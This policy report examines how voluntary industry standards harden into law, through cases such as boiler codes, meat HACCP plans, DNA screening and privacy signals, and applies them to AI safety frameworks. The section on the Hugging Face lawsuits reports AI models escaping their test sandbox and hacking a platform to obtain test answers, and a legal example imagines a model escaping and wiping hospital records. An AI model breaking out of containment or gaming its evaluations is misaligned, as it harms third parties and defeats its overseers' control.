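If these standards are law, charging people to read them is hard to defend. In 2018 two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused, citing the standards body's copyright and finding no public interest strong enough to override it (Verfassungsblog, 2024). A lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice set that judgment aside and annulled the refusal (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment*). It found an overriding public interest in letting people see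 the rules that apply to them. Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money*, summarises the ruling as meaning that harmonised standards should be freely accessible.

The Court did not decide whether copyright protects the standards or who should pay for writing them. Standards bodies fund much of their work from sales, so free access could leave them more dependent on membership fees or public money. American courts have been moving in a similar direction. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that Public.Resource.Org could post incorporated standards online for non-commercial purposes.

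A presumption of conformity is also no use until a standard exists. After the 2016 ruling, the Commission vetted draft standards more strictly because it was now answerable for them as part of EU law, and industry groups complained of a growing backlog. Legislators can partly make up for a missing standard with a code of practice, as they did for general-purpose AI models.

### The EU's disinformation code

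EU law adopted the code on disinformation more loosely. In April 2018 the European Commission called on online platforms to agree on a code, and warned that it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed one that autumn. They promised, among other things, to cut advertising revenue for those who spread disinformation, label political advertisements and close fake accounts. In 2020 the Commission found that companies were applying the code unevenly and that it lacked good measures of success. A much longer version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Companies could choose which ones to sign up to.

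By then the EU had agreed on the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society. The Act lets the Commission encourage codes of conduct as a way of meeting this duty. In February 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators recognised the disinformation code as one of these codes. Since 1 July 2025, when the recognition took effect, the independent auditors who examine each of the largest platforms every year must also check whether it has kept its commitments under the code.

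Signing the code is still voluntary, and breaking a commitment is not in itself a breach of the Act. But regulators can treat compliance with the code as evidence that a platform is managing its risks, and can count an unexplained refusal to join against the platform. A company that neither signs nor complies with the code must show that it is reducing the same risks another way, or face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Compliance therefore protects a company less than a presumption of conformity would, though companies are also under less pressure to comply than if regulators ordered them to.

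Companies can weaken this arrangement by promising less when they see the change coming. Twitter left the code in May 2023, a few months before the Act began to apply to the company. In January 2025, shortly before the code gained its new status, Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checking to search results or YouTube videos and would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments. Other large platforms also dropped measures. Some of them might have done so anyway, because political pressure in the United States had turned against fact-checking. But a company has an obvious reason to drop an optional promise before auditors begin checking it, so the change reduced the number of commitments even as it made the remaining ones more credible.

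### Food companies' hazard plans

Boiler codes and harmonised standards rely on experts to write one set of instructions for a whole industry. This doesn't work well for food companies because their hazards differ too much, as between a sausage factory and a fish cannery. Regulators have instead required food companies to write their own plans, using a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP).

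The food company Pillsbury began developing the method in 1959, with NASA and US Army researchers, to keep astronauts from getting food poisoning in space. The usual safeguard was to test samples of the finished food, which works badly when contamination is rare. Suppose one package in 1,000 contains dangerous bacteria. An inspector who tests 60 packages has a 94% chance of finding nothing wrong. To cut that chance to 5%, the inspector would have to test about 3,000, and testing destroys the food. Pillsbury decided to control the production process instead, by working out where each hazard could arise and checking those points continuously.

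In a plant that makes cooked sausages, for example, the plan might work like this:

1. The company identifies *Salmonella* in the raw meat as a hazard.
2. It makes the oven a critical control point, because cooking kills the bacteria.
3. It sets a critical limit, such as an internal temperature of 71°C.
4. Workers measure the temperature of every batch.
5. If a batch falls short, they cook it again or destroy it, and find out what went wrong.
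6. Supervisors check the thermometers and the procedure.
7. The company keeps records of all this.

Pillsbury presented HACCP publicly in 1971, and the US Food and Drug Administration soon used HACCP principles in rules for canned food, after a death from botulism. Elsewhere, adoption was mostly voluntary and patchy for two decades. Government meat inspectors relied largely on sight, touch and smell, as they had since 1906, methods that cannot detect bacteria.

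In early 1993, undercooked hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box infected more than 700 people with a strain of *E. coli*, and four children died. The US Department of Agriculture banned that strain from raw ground beef in 1994. In July 1996 it issued a rule requiring every federally inspected meat and poultry plant to have a HACCP plan. Large plants had to comply by January 1998, small ones by January 1999, and very small ones by January 2000.

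The department does not approve these plans in advance. Its inspectors check that a plan covers what the rule requires, that workers follow it and that the records are credible. If the system is inadequate, the department can withhold its mark of inspection, without which a plant cannot legally sell its meat. The 1996 rule also set limits on how often *Salmonella* could turn up in the department's own tests, based on the national average for each type of product. These limits let the government find plants whose plans were inadequate even when workers followed them.

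### Evidence that the meat rule worked

Contamination fell after the rule took effect. Surveys before the rule found *Salmonella* on about 20% of chicken carcasses and in 7.5% of ground beef samples. By 2002, the department's tests found it on about 11.5% of chicken carcasses and in under 3% of ground beef samples. But the chicken figure rose every year after that, to about 16% in 2005, with the HACCP requirement still in force. These numbers are imperfect because the department designed its tests to check individual plants, not to estimate a national rate, and the mix of plants it tested changed from year to year.

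Illness figures are harder to interpret. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that infections with the *E. coli* strain from the 1993 outbreak were 42% less common in 2004 than in 1996–98, while *Salmonella* infections were only 8% less common. People also catch both from other sources, such as vegetables and eggs. Apart from the rule, restaurants cooked hamburgers more thoroughly after 1993, slaughterhouses installed steam treatments for carcasses, and the 1994 ban gave beef companies a separate reason to look for *E. coli*. No similar group of American plants stayed outside the rule for comparison. Large and small plants had different deadlines, which allows a partial comparison, but they also differ in many other ways. The rule probably reduced contamination, at least for several years, but nobody can say with much confidence how many illnesses it prevented.

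In 2002 Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office, reported that inspectors were failing to spot or record serious flaws in companies' plans, including hazards the plans left out. An inspector who checks only whether workers follow the plan will miss such flaws.

The *Salmonella* limits could have exposed some of the bad plans, but a court weakened them. Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground meat bought from slaughterhouses, failed three rounds of tests, with 47% of its samples positive in the first. When the department moved to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant, the company sued. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that the law allowed the department to regulate conditions inside a plant but not bacteria that had arrived in the raw meat. The department kept testing, but it could no longer close a plant just for failing the tests.

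### The closest precedent for AI safety frameworks

A law that requires an AI developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, as California's SB 53 does, resembles the meat rule more than the boiler code. Legislators cannot incorporate a detailed standard for preventing catastrophic AI risks, because no standards body has produced one that experts broadly accept. The developer also knows far more than the government about its models, as a meat company does about its production line. The documents have similar parts too. A framework's capability thresholds correspond to a food plan's critical limits, and the responses it promises correspond to the plan's steps for handling a failed batch.

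The comparison between meat plants and AI developers is weakest on thresholds. Microbiologists know how much heat kills *Salmonella*, so an inspector can tell whether a limit of 71°C is adequate. Nobody has comparable evidence about how much help with biology a model can safely give, or which safeguards would be enough. A meat plant also repeats the same process thousands of times and can learn from small failures, while an AI developer may change its methods with every new model.

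Requiring a company to follow its plan also does little if the plan is vague. An inspector would not accept a sausage maker's plan to cook its meat "appropriately", but researchers who assessed AI developers' frameworks in 2025 found many promises that were about as vague. The US meat rule addressed this problem by specifying what every plan had to contain, sending inspectors into plants and testing the product separately. A law on AI frameworks without any of these measures would make it an offence for a company to break its promises but let the company decide how much to promise.

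## How courts, regulators and buyers enforce voluntary commitments

A company's safety promises can have legal consequences even if no statute required them. People who are harmed can cite the promises in a lawsuit, regulators can treat them as claims made to customers, and buyers can write them into contracts. Some legislatures also reward companies for following a voluntary framework.

### Negligence and industry custom

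In a negligence case, the injured party generally has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the harm. The standard of care is the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable party. Statutes rarely define it in detail, so lawyers on both sides present evidence of what other companies in the industry do.

The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed storm warnings that would have led them to take shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the appeals court still held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually reasonable but cannot be the final test, because "a whole calling may have unduly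 lagged" in adopting a useful device.

Hand later gave a rough formula for what is reasonable. A party should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. A $50,000 safeguard that removes a 1% chance of a $20 million loss is worth $200,000, so a company that omits it may be negligent even if all its competitors omit it too. In a lawsuit over catastrophic AI risks, the two sides would disagree enormously about the probability, which makes evidence of custom more important.

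American courts still treat industry custom only as evidence. A defendant that followed it has a good argument, and one that departed from it needs to explain why, but neither fact decides the case. AI developers therefore can't protect themselves just by agreeing on a low standard.

Suppose a developer's published framework promises that staff will monitor every hacking test, but one test runs unmonitored and the model escapes and wipes a hospital's records. The hospital could use the framework to show that the developer foresaw the danger and considered monitoring affordable, and then argue that a reasonable developer would have kept the promise. It would still have to prove that someone monitoring the test would have noticed in time.

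The developer would reply that its own rules are not the legal standard. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a woman sued after a spectator returning to his seat in the dark fell on her. New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and is not even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. If it were, companies would have a reason to write less demanding rules.

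If the developer had kept its promise, it could use the framework in its defence, especially if the framework was stricter than its competitors'. The court could still find, under *The T.J. Hooper*, that the whole industry had done too little. A vague framework would help neither side much, because neither could show whether the developer had complied with it.

### Promises as representations

Deception law can apply even when there has been no physical accident. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove intent. California's Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading business statements. The state's attorney general can sue under it without showing that anyone lost money, but private plaintiffs must show that they lost money themselves.

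A company can be sued for making false statements about its voluntary code. In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of its suppliers' factories partly by describing the protections in its code of conduct. An activist, Marc Kasky, sued under California law, alleging that the statements were false. In 2002 the state's supreme court ruled that the statements were commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech. Nike settled the following year for $1.5 million, so no court decided whether its statements were true.

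Investors who sue for securities fraud have more to prove. They must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misstated something important, and that they relied on the misstatement and lost money as a result. Courts also reject claims based on general statements of good intentions. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 over breaches of its ethics code, shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting the code. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2017, finding that such codes express aspirations.

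The case against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers compromised, shows how much specific wording matters. A page on the company's website described its password rules and its limits on employees' access to systems. In July 2024 a federal judge allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission to pursue a fraud claim based on that page, but dismissed claims based on vaguer press releases and blog posts. The ruling was preliminary and assumed the agency's allegations were true, and the agency dropped the case in November 2025.

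Deception law works better on a developer's claims about what it is already doing than on its promises about the future. A claim about current practice, such as "Staff monitor every test," is false if staff don't do so. A promise such as "We will pause development if a model reaches this threshold" describes an intention, and it is generally fraudulent only if the company never meant to keep it. Deception law is therefore weakest on the if-then commitments at the core of frontier AI safety frameworks.

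### Contracts and public purchasing

Visa, Mastercard and other card networks issued the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard in 2004. One of its rules forbids merchants to keep a card's security code after a payment has gone through. The networks require banks to make merchants comply, and the banks put this requirement in their merchant contracts. A merchant that refuses may lose the ability to take cards, and one that suffers a breach may face large charges. After hackers stole card data from the retailer Genesco, Visa collected more than $13 million from Genesco's banks, which passed the cost on to Genesco.

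Three states then wrote all or part of the standard into law:

- Minnesota (2007) banned merchants from keeping security codes and certain other card data, and made those that did so pay banks' costs after a breach.
- Nevada (2009) required businesses that accept cards to follow the current version of the whole standard. It also protected those that complied from damages after a breach, unless they had been grossly negligent or had acted deliberately.
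- Washington (2010) made large card-handling businesses that failed to take reasonable care pay banks' costs of replacing cards, but exempted those with a recent certificate of compliance.

Nevada's law requires merchants to follow the current version of the card security standard, so a council set up by the card networks can change what the law requires. Minnesota's law gave banks a new way to sue. After hackers stole data on about 40 million cards from Target in 2013, a federal judge allowed banks' claims under that law and for negligence to proceed, and Target later agreed to pay them about $39 million. But most states never wrote the standard into law, and merchants there follow it because their contracts require it.

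Governments can also make standards binding through the contracts they sign as buyers. US defence contracts require companies that hold certain sensitive information to follow cybersecurity requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. A contractor that lies about its compliance to get paid can owe three times the government's losses. In 2022 Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket-engine maker, paid $9 million to settle a whistleblower's claim that it had misrepresented its compliance.

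A hospital or government department could likewise make an AI developer's framework a term of its contract. But usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and a serious AI accident could mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developer.

An agreement with a regulator partly avoids this problem. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement with OpenAI when he cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises Politico's reporting.

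### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

A safe harbour gives legal protection to those who follow a specified practice. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as designing a system to encourage self-harm. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. It gives a company a defence if the company discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's risk-management guidance for generative AI, or with another recognised framework.

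The defence is a smaller reward for following NIST's guidance than it sounds, because a company can also use it after discovering the violation through testing or user feedback, without following any framework. The bans also cover only intentional conduct, so a company that takes NIST's guidance seriously is unlikely to need the defence.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act relied much more on NIST's framework. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Companies using these systems had to run a risk-management programme, and the framework was one of the benchmarks for it. A company that found and fixed a violation also had a defence if it followed the framework or an equivalent.

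None of this took effect. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* notes that legislators postponed the Act to June 2026 and that xAI sued on 9 April to block it. The legislature then replaced it with a narrower law, due to apply from January 2027, that focuses on notifying people of automated decisions and letting them challenge the results. The new law dropped the mandatory risk-management programme and the defence tied to NIST's framework, so companies that had adopted the framework to prepare for the Act lost that defence before they could use it.

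### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off. The models were supposed to have internet access only through an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, they exploited a flaw in that service to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after inferring that it might hold the test answers.

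California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

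The suit rests on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with the safety or comfort of a whole community. The broken policies support the deception claim mainly as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. The nuisance claim does not depend on any promise. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous. Bonta would have to extend that reasoning from a product in people's houses to the risk of future hacking.

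OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). As of 6 December, the case is at its opening stage and the court has not ruled on any of the claims.

The complaint's title page cites only these older, general laws, not SB 53, California's frontier AI law. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. KQED explains that the requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. State officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

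A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued OpenAI on 29 September. LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer-crime law and seeks a court order against further unauthorised access, not damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST faces two main obstacles. First, it was not the victim of the breach. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes LASST's argument that it was injured because its staff diverted dozens of hours to briefing officials and the public. This argument is plausible, since the state's supreme court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. Second, the computer-crime law covers "knowingly" gaining access. A California statute stops developers from arguing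 that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but that does not prove anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

In November, four advocacy groups jointly sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the developers' own warnings as evidence that they knew the danger. One is Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Bonta, by contrast, accuses OpenAI of reassuring the public too much. A developer that changes its tone to reduce one of these legal risks may therefore increase the other.

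### Whether voluntary AI frameworks are "de facto" law

The rulings on tugs, shoes and software support the claim that courts may consider voluntary standards as evidence and may treat specific public statements as enforceable representations. They do not support the stronger claim, which lawyers sometimes make to clients, that voluntary AI frameworks are already "de facto" law.

Rulings about AI itself add little so far. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue negligence and product-liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The case, which later settled, concerned the product's design, not a safety framework. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, are suing OpenAI on similar grounds, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Federal Trade Commission's settlement with DoNotPay was ordinary enforcement against an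 advertising claim, because the company had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one.

None of these cases established that a developer must follow its own safety framework, or NIST's. Bonta's suit could come closer if the court finds that OpenAI's descriptions of its testing were specific and untrue. Even then, the court would be punishing OpenAI for misleading statements, so OpenAI could comply by describing its practices more modestly.

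Developers have also weakened their promises, which they could not do with a law. An assessment by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger thresholds, according to KQED.

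## Commitments that stayed voluntary or were later relaxed

Some programmes stayed voluntary, failed, or became law and were then cut back, unlike boiler codes and meat-safety plans. For AI, the closest to a full list is Arizona State University's database of 634 soft-law programmes published between 2001 and 2019.

### What the soft-law database measures

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant built the database through a scoping review, a broad search meant to map a field. They included any programme that met their definition of soft law and concerned the governance of AI, whoever had issued it. According to Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, they then labelled each programme using up to 107 variables and themes, including who created it and how its creators planned to carry it out.

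Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcement or implementation. Marchant describes the same finding in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), writing that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. The 30% figure is generous because *Soft law 2.0* counts staff training and internal committees as mechanisms, alongside checks by outsiders. Some of the other programmes may have had internal procedures that were never published.

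The database cannot show how many programmes became law, because it records only what each one contained at publication. In Carnegie Council's *Enfoques de Derecho indicativo para la gobernanza de la IA* (2021), Gutierrez explains that the project set out to study soft law's past, present and future, and that the database covered the present.

Most of the programmes were also unlikely to harden into law. About 79% were recommendations, strategies or statements of principle. A national strategy that calls for more AI education, for example, gives a company no commitment to break. Another 111 programmes, about 18% of the total, are closer to rules that a company could follow: 60 standards, 23 professional guidelines or codes of conduct, 16 certification or voluntary programmes, and 12 voluntary moratoriums or bans. Tracing these would be the best way to find out how often AI soft law hardens.

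### Recombinant DNA and conditions on research funding

In 1974, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms asked their colleagues to pause some experiments until they understood the risks. They agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines on how laboratories should contain and review such work.

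NIH made compliance with its guidelines a condition of its grants. Institutions that accept NIH money for this kind of research must now apply the guidelines to all such research, including privately funded projects. In 1977, Congress considered several bills that would have extended the rules to everyone, but passed none of them. Companies not covered by the rules could comply voluntarily, and some cities passed their own laws.

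NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as experiments failed to find the dangers scientists had feared. It could do this without asking Congress to amend a statute. The funding condition had also weakened the case for passing a statute, since it already covered most of the laboratories that worried people.

### Gene synthesis screening

Companies that make DNA from sequences sent by customers took much longer to come under a similar condition. In 2002, researchers showed they could build a working poliovirus from DNA bought this way. Some suppliers were already screening orders voluntarily. Their software compared each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens, and staff followed up any match before deciding whether to fill the order.

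*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how weak this system was at first. In June 2006, a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to order a harmless fragment of smallpox DNA and had it sent to a house in London. That summer, seven suppliers formed a consortium to harmonise their screening and lobby for regulation they considered sensible.

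In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and proposed that federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that followed them. But a government working group preferred voluntary guidance because officials could update it more easily and would not have to set up a regulator. The government's 2010 guidance was optional even for researchers on federal grants. The government did not adopt the board's funding condition until 2024.

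During those years, suppliers did more than the law required. In 2009 two of the largest proposed a cheaper check that left out human experts, but withdrew it within months after critics called it less effective than the screening many companies already did. A 2015 review found that compliance with the government's guidance was widespread. But screening was becoming a heavier burden, because the price of DNA kept falling while experts still had to examine suspicious orders.

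According to Epstein and colleagues, 36 of 38 companies in a 2024 test supplied disguised pieces of DNA from which a skilled person could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the 38 belonged to the main industry consortium, which replied that its members had screened correctly and knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The test is good evidence that disguised orders can get past screening software, but it doesn't show whether the companies would have supplied a stranger without a university's reputation.

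The 2024 funding condition was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it within 90 days. They missed the deadline by 15 months, and Epstein and colleagues found that researchers were confused about which rules applied in the meantime.

The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes its terms. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that NIST has verified. They must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight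 years. The 2024 version relied on suppliers' own statements that they complied.

A researcher who breaks the policy's rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also falls under the False Claims Act, the fraud law the government uses against defence contractors who misstate their cybersecurity. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

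A funding condition reaches unusually far in this market. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites estimates that about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding, so a supplier that refuses to screen gives up most of its potential buyers. But a company that sells only to private laboratories can ignore the policy and undercut those that comply. Major US suppliers have endorsed a law covering everyone, as would be expected since they already pay for screening.

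The policy has technical gaps too. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) relays experts' criticisms from the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who took part in the 2024 test, points out that an attacker could order many pieces shorter than the 50-unit threshold from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in use.

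Elsewhere, legislators have proposed broader mandates but have mostly not passed them. The table combines NTI's account with that of *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

| Place | Measure | Coverage | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House policy | Purchases by federally funded researchers | Taking effect in stages until October 2027 |
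| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 | All suppliers selling in the country | Pending, alongside a House bill |
| California | 2022 purchasing law | The state university system | In force |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All suppliers, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | 2024 guidance | Suppliers and users | Voluntary |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers | Stalled over provisions on genetically modified organisms |

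Screening in the United States has therefore become only partly binding. A future president could rewrite the policy, as Trump did with the previous one, and NIST's work on it depends on funding from Congress.

### Video game ratings

American video game ratings stayed private because the Constitution blocked the obvious law. In December 1993, senators held hearings on violent games such as *Mortal Kombat* and threatened to create a federal ratings body if the industry did not act. Publishers set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board the following year. *Soft law 2.0* cites game ratings as an example of companies adopting a programme to avoid government interference.

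The board has no legal power to make publishers submit their games, but the main console makers require a rating and most large retailers refuse to stock games without one. The board can also fine publishers that hide content from it. Marchant describes similar private enforcement in stem-cell research, where scientists must follow agreed standards to publish in leading journals.

California tried to add a legal penalty in 2005 with a law that banned the sale or rental of violent video games to children and fined offenders up to $1,000. The industry sued before the law took effect. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the First Amendment protects games as it does books and films, and that California had not shown a strong enough reason to restrict them.

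The industry's own system helped it win. The Court observed that ratings and retailers' policies already did much to keep violent games from children, so a law would fill only a modest gap. In an undercover survey that the Federal Trade Commission published that year, 13% of unaccompanied teenagers were able to buy a game rated for adults or older teenagers, compared with 38% for DVDs of R-rated films.

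In July 2012, Britain gave legal force to the ratings of PEGI, a European system that the industry had also created, and made it an offence to sell a game to a child below the age on its label. Publishers in both Britain and the United States already used detailed ratings, but British legislators faced no equivalent of the First Amendment. They also had a tradition of regulating video recordings, so the First Amendment may not explain the whole difference between the two countries.

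### Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control

Do Not Track was a browser setting that let users tell websites they did not want to be tracked. When it was on, the browser added a short line to each request it sent to load a page. This signal did not block tracking, so it depended on websites and advertisers choosing to obey it.

The Federal Trade Commission supported the idea of a Do Not Track signal in 2010, and browser makers soon added a setting to send it. In February 2012, the main US advertising alliance promised at a White House event to honour the signal. A group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes technical standards for the web, tried to define what honouring it would require. Privacy groups wanted companies to stop collecting data about users who sent the signal. Advertisers wanted to keep collecting data for many purposes and mainly stop showing those users targeted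 advertisements.

Microsoft then switched the setting on by default in Internet Explorer. Advertisers argued that a default did not express a user's choice, and refused to honour the signal. They also had a commercial reason to object, since honouring it would cost them much more if everyone with a new Windows computer sent it than if only a few privacy enthusiasts did. The standards group closed in 2019 without an agreed standard. Congress had not passed any of the bills that would have required companies to honour the signal, and a 2013 California law only required websites to disclose how they responded to it, so a website could comply by disclosing that it ignored the signal.

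Global Privacy Control, which a group of researchers, publishers and browser companies launched in 2020, uses almost the same technology, but California law had already given its signal legal force. The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 gave people the right to tell businesses to stop selling their personal information, and regulations issued in 2020 required businesses to accept a browser signal as such a request.

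California's attorney general soon enforced this. The cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had sold customers' data without telling them and had ignored the signal. Several other states now require businesses to honour such signals. Another California law, passed in 2025, will require browser makers to include the setting from 1 January 2027.

California created the legal right before anyone launched the signal. Usually the standard comes first, as with boilers, where engineers wrote a standard and legislators then adopted it. California's legislature also avoided the argument over the meaning of "tracking" by giving people a narrower right, which initially covered only the sale of data.

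### Climate disclosure

Voluntary climate reporting quickly became mandatory, and the requirements were later partly relaxed. In 2015 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, set up a task force on how companies should tell investors about climate risks. In 2017 the task force recommended 11 voluntary disclosures, such as who on the board oversees climate risk and how much greenhouse gas the company emits. A property company, for example, might report how many of its buildings were in areas likely to flood.

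Many large companies and investors endorsed the recommendations, which made them easy for governments to adopt. New Zealand passed a law based on them in 2021, and Britain required its largest companies to make similar disclosures from April 2022. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued its own rule in March 2024. Opponents sued, arguing partly that Congress had not authorized the agency to regulate climate reporting. The SEC suspended the rule in April 2024 and stopped defending it in court in March 2025, after a change of administration.

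The EU went much further with its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, in force since January 2023, which added other environmental and social subjects and would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies. Many of them had never reported on climate risks voluntarily. Business groups complained about the cost, and by late 2024 EU leaders were increasingly worried that European companies were falling behind American and Chinese ones.

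In February 2025 the European Commission proposed cutting the number of companies covered by the reporting duty by about 80%. Two months later the EU postponed the duty by two years for companies that had not yet started reporting. The final amendments, adopted in February 2026, went further than the Commission's proposal and limit the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. Trade was a secondary pressure, as the EU had promised the United States in August 2025 that the directive would not unduly restrict transatlantic trade.

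The EU kept the mandate for the largest companies, which were the most likely to have reported voluntarily before. This suggests that legislators had moved too far beyond existing practice. However, the cuts also reflected a broader political turn against regulation, and a narrower law might have been cut back too.

### Conditions that favour hardening

The following list is an original synthesis of the cases described so far. It has not been tested on other cases, and it naturally fits most of these few because it was drawn from them.

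1. **A galvanising event.** The Brockton explosion preceded the first state boiler codes, and a deadly outbreak preceded the meat rule. Such events give legislators a reason to act soon.
2. **A requirement specific enough to check.** An inspector can look for a stamp on a boiler, and a regulator can test whether a website responds to a privacy signal. Nobody could check compliance with Do Not Track while its supporters disagreed about what it required.
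3. **Large companies that already comply.** They show that the requirement is affordable, and may want the law to bind cheaper rivals, as DNA suppliers do.
4. **An authority with jurisdiction.** The US meat department already had inspectors in every plant. The SEC had to defend its right to regulate climate reporting at all.
5. **No constitutional or trade barrier.** The First Amendment stopped California's video game law despite public concern and a rating system that already worked.

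The conditions also influence one another. Large companies may comply early because they expect a law, so their compliance can both result from the threat of legislation and help make voluntary commitments legally binding.

Automatic emergency braking fits the first condition badly, because Congress made it mandatory even though no single disaster comparable to Brockton had occurred. Gene synthesis screening also fits badly, since nobody is known to have carried out an attack with synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins attribute the recent interest in screening partly to the coronavirus pandemic and fears about AI. They count three federal actions between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022, although the later figure includes letters from members of Congress. A general rise in concern may therefore have the same effect as a disaster, but it is much harder to identify in advance.

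Global Privacy Control is the clearest exception to the third condition. California made the signal binding even though much of the advertising industry had resisted its predecessor for years. The European carmakers' CO2 agreement is another exception, because regulators legislated after the industry had fallen behind on its promise. Legislators may act because voluntary compliance has shown that a rule is workable, or because companies have not complied without one.

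Climate disclosure met most of the conditions in the EU, and the largest companies there still have to report. But the conditions concern how a commitment becomes law and do not predict whether the law will last. The 2024 gene synthesis policy was also relaxed within days of its start date, although suppliers supported screening and no court had ruled against it.

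## How technical systems acquire new uses

A system that a company builds voluntarily can gain new uses as well as legal force. In several well-documented cases, this happened in roughly the following way:

1. A company built a system for a purpose that almost everyone supported, such as blocking images of child abuse.
2. The system became cheap to run, because the company had already paid for the equipment and automated most of the work.
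3. Someone with a different problem pointed out that the system already existed.
4. A court, a regulator or the company itself extended it to the new purpose.
5. The original safeguards did not always follow, or did not suit the new purpose.

Web filtering by British internet providers followed this sequence closely. Hash matching, which recognises copies of known images, followed parts of it, as did crash recorders in cars.

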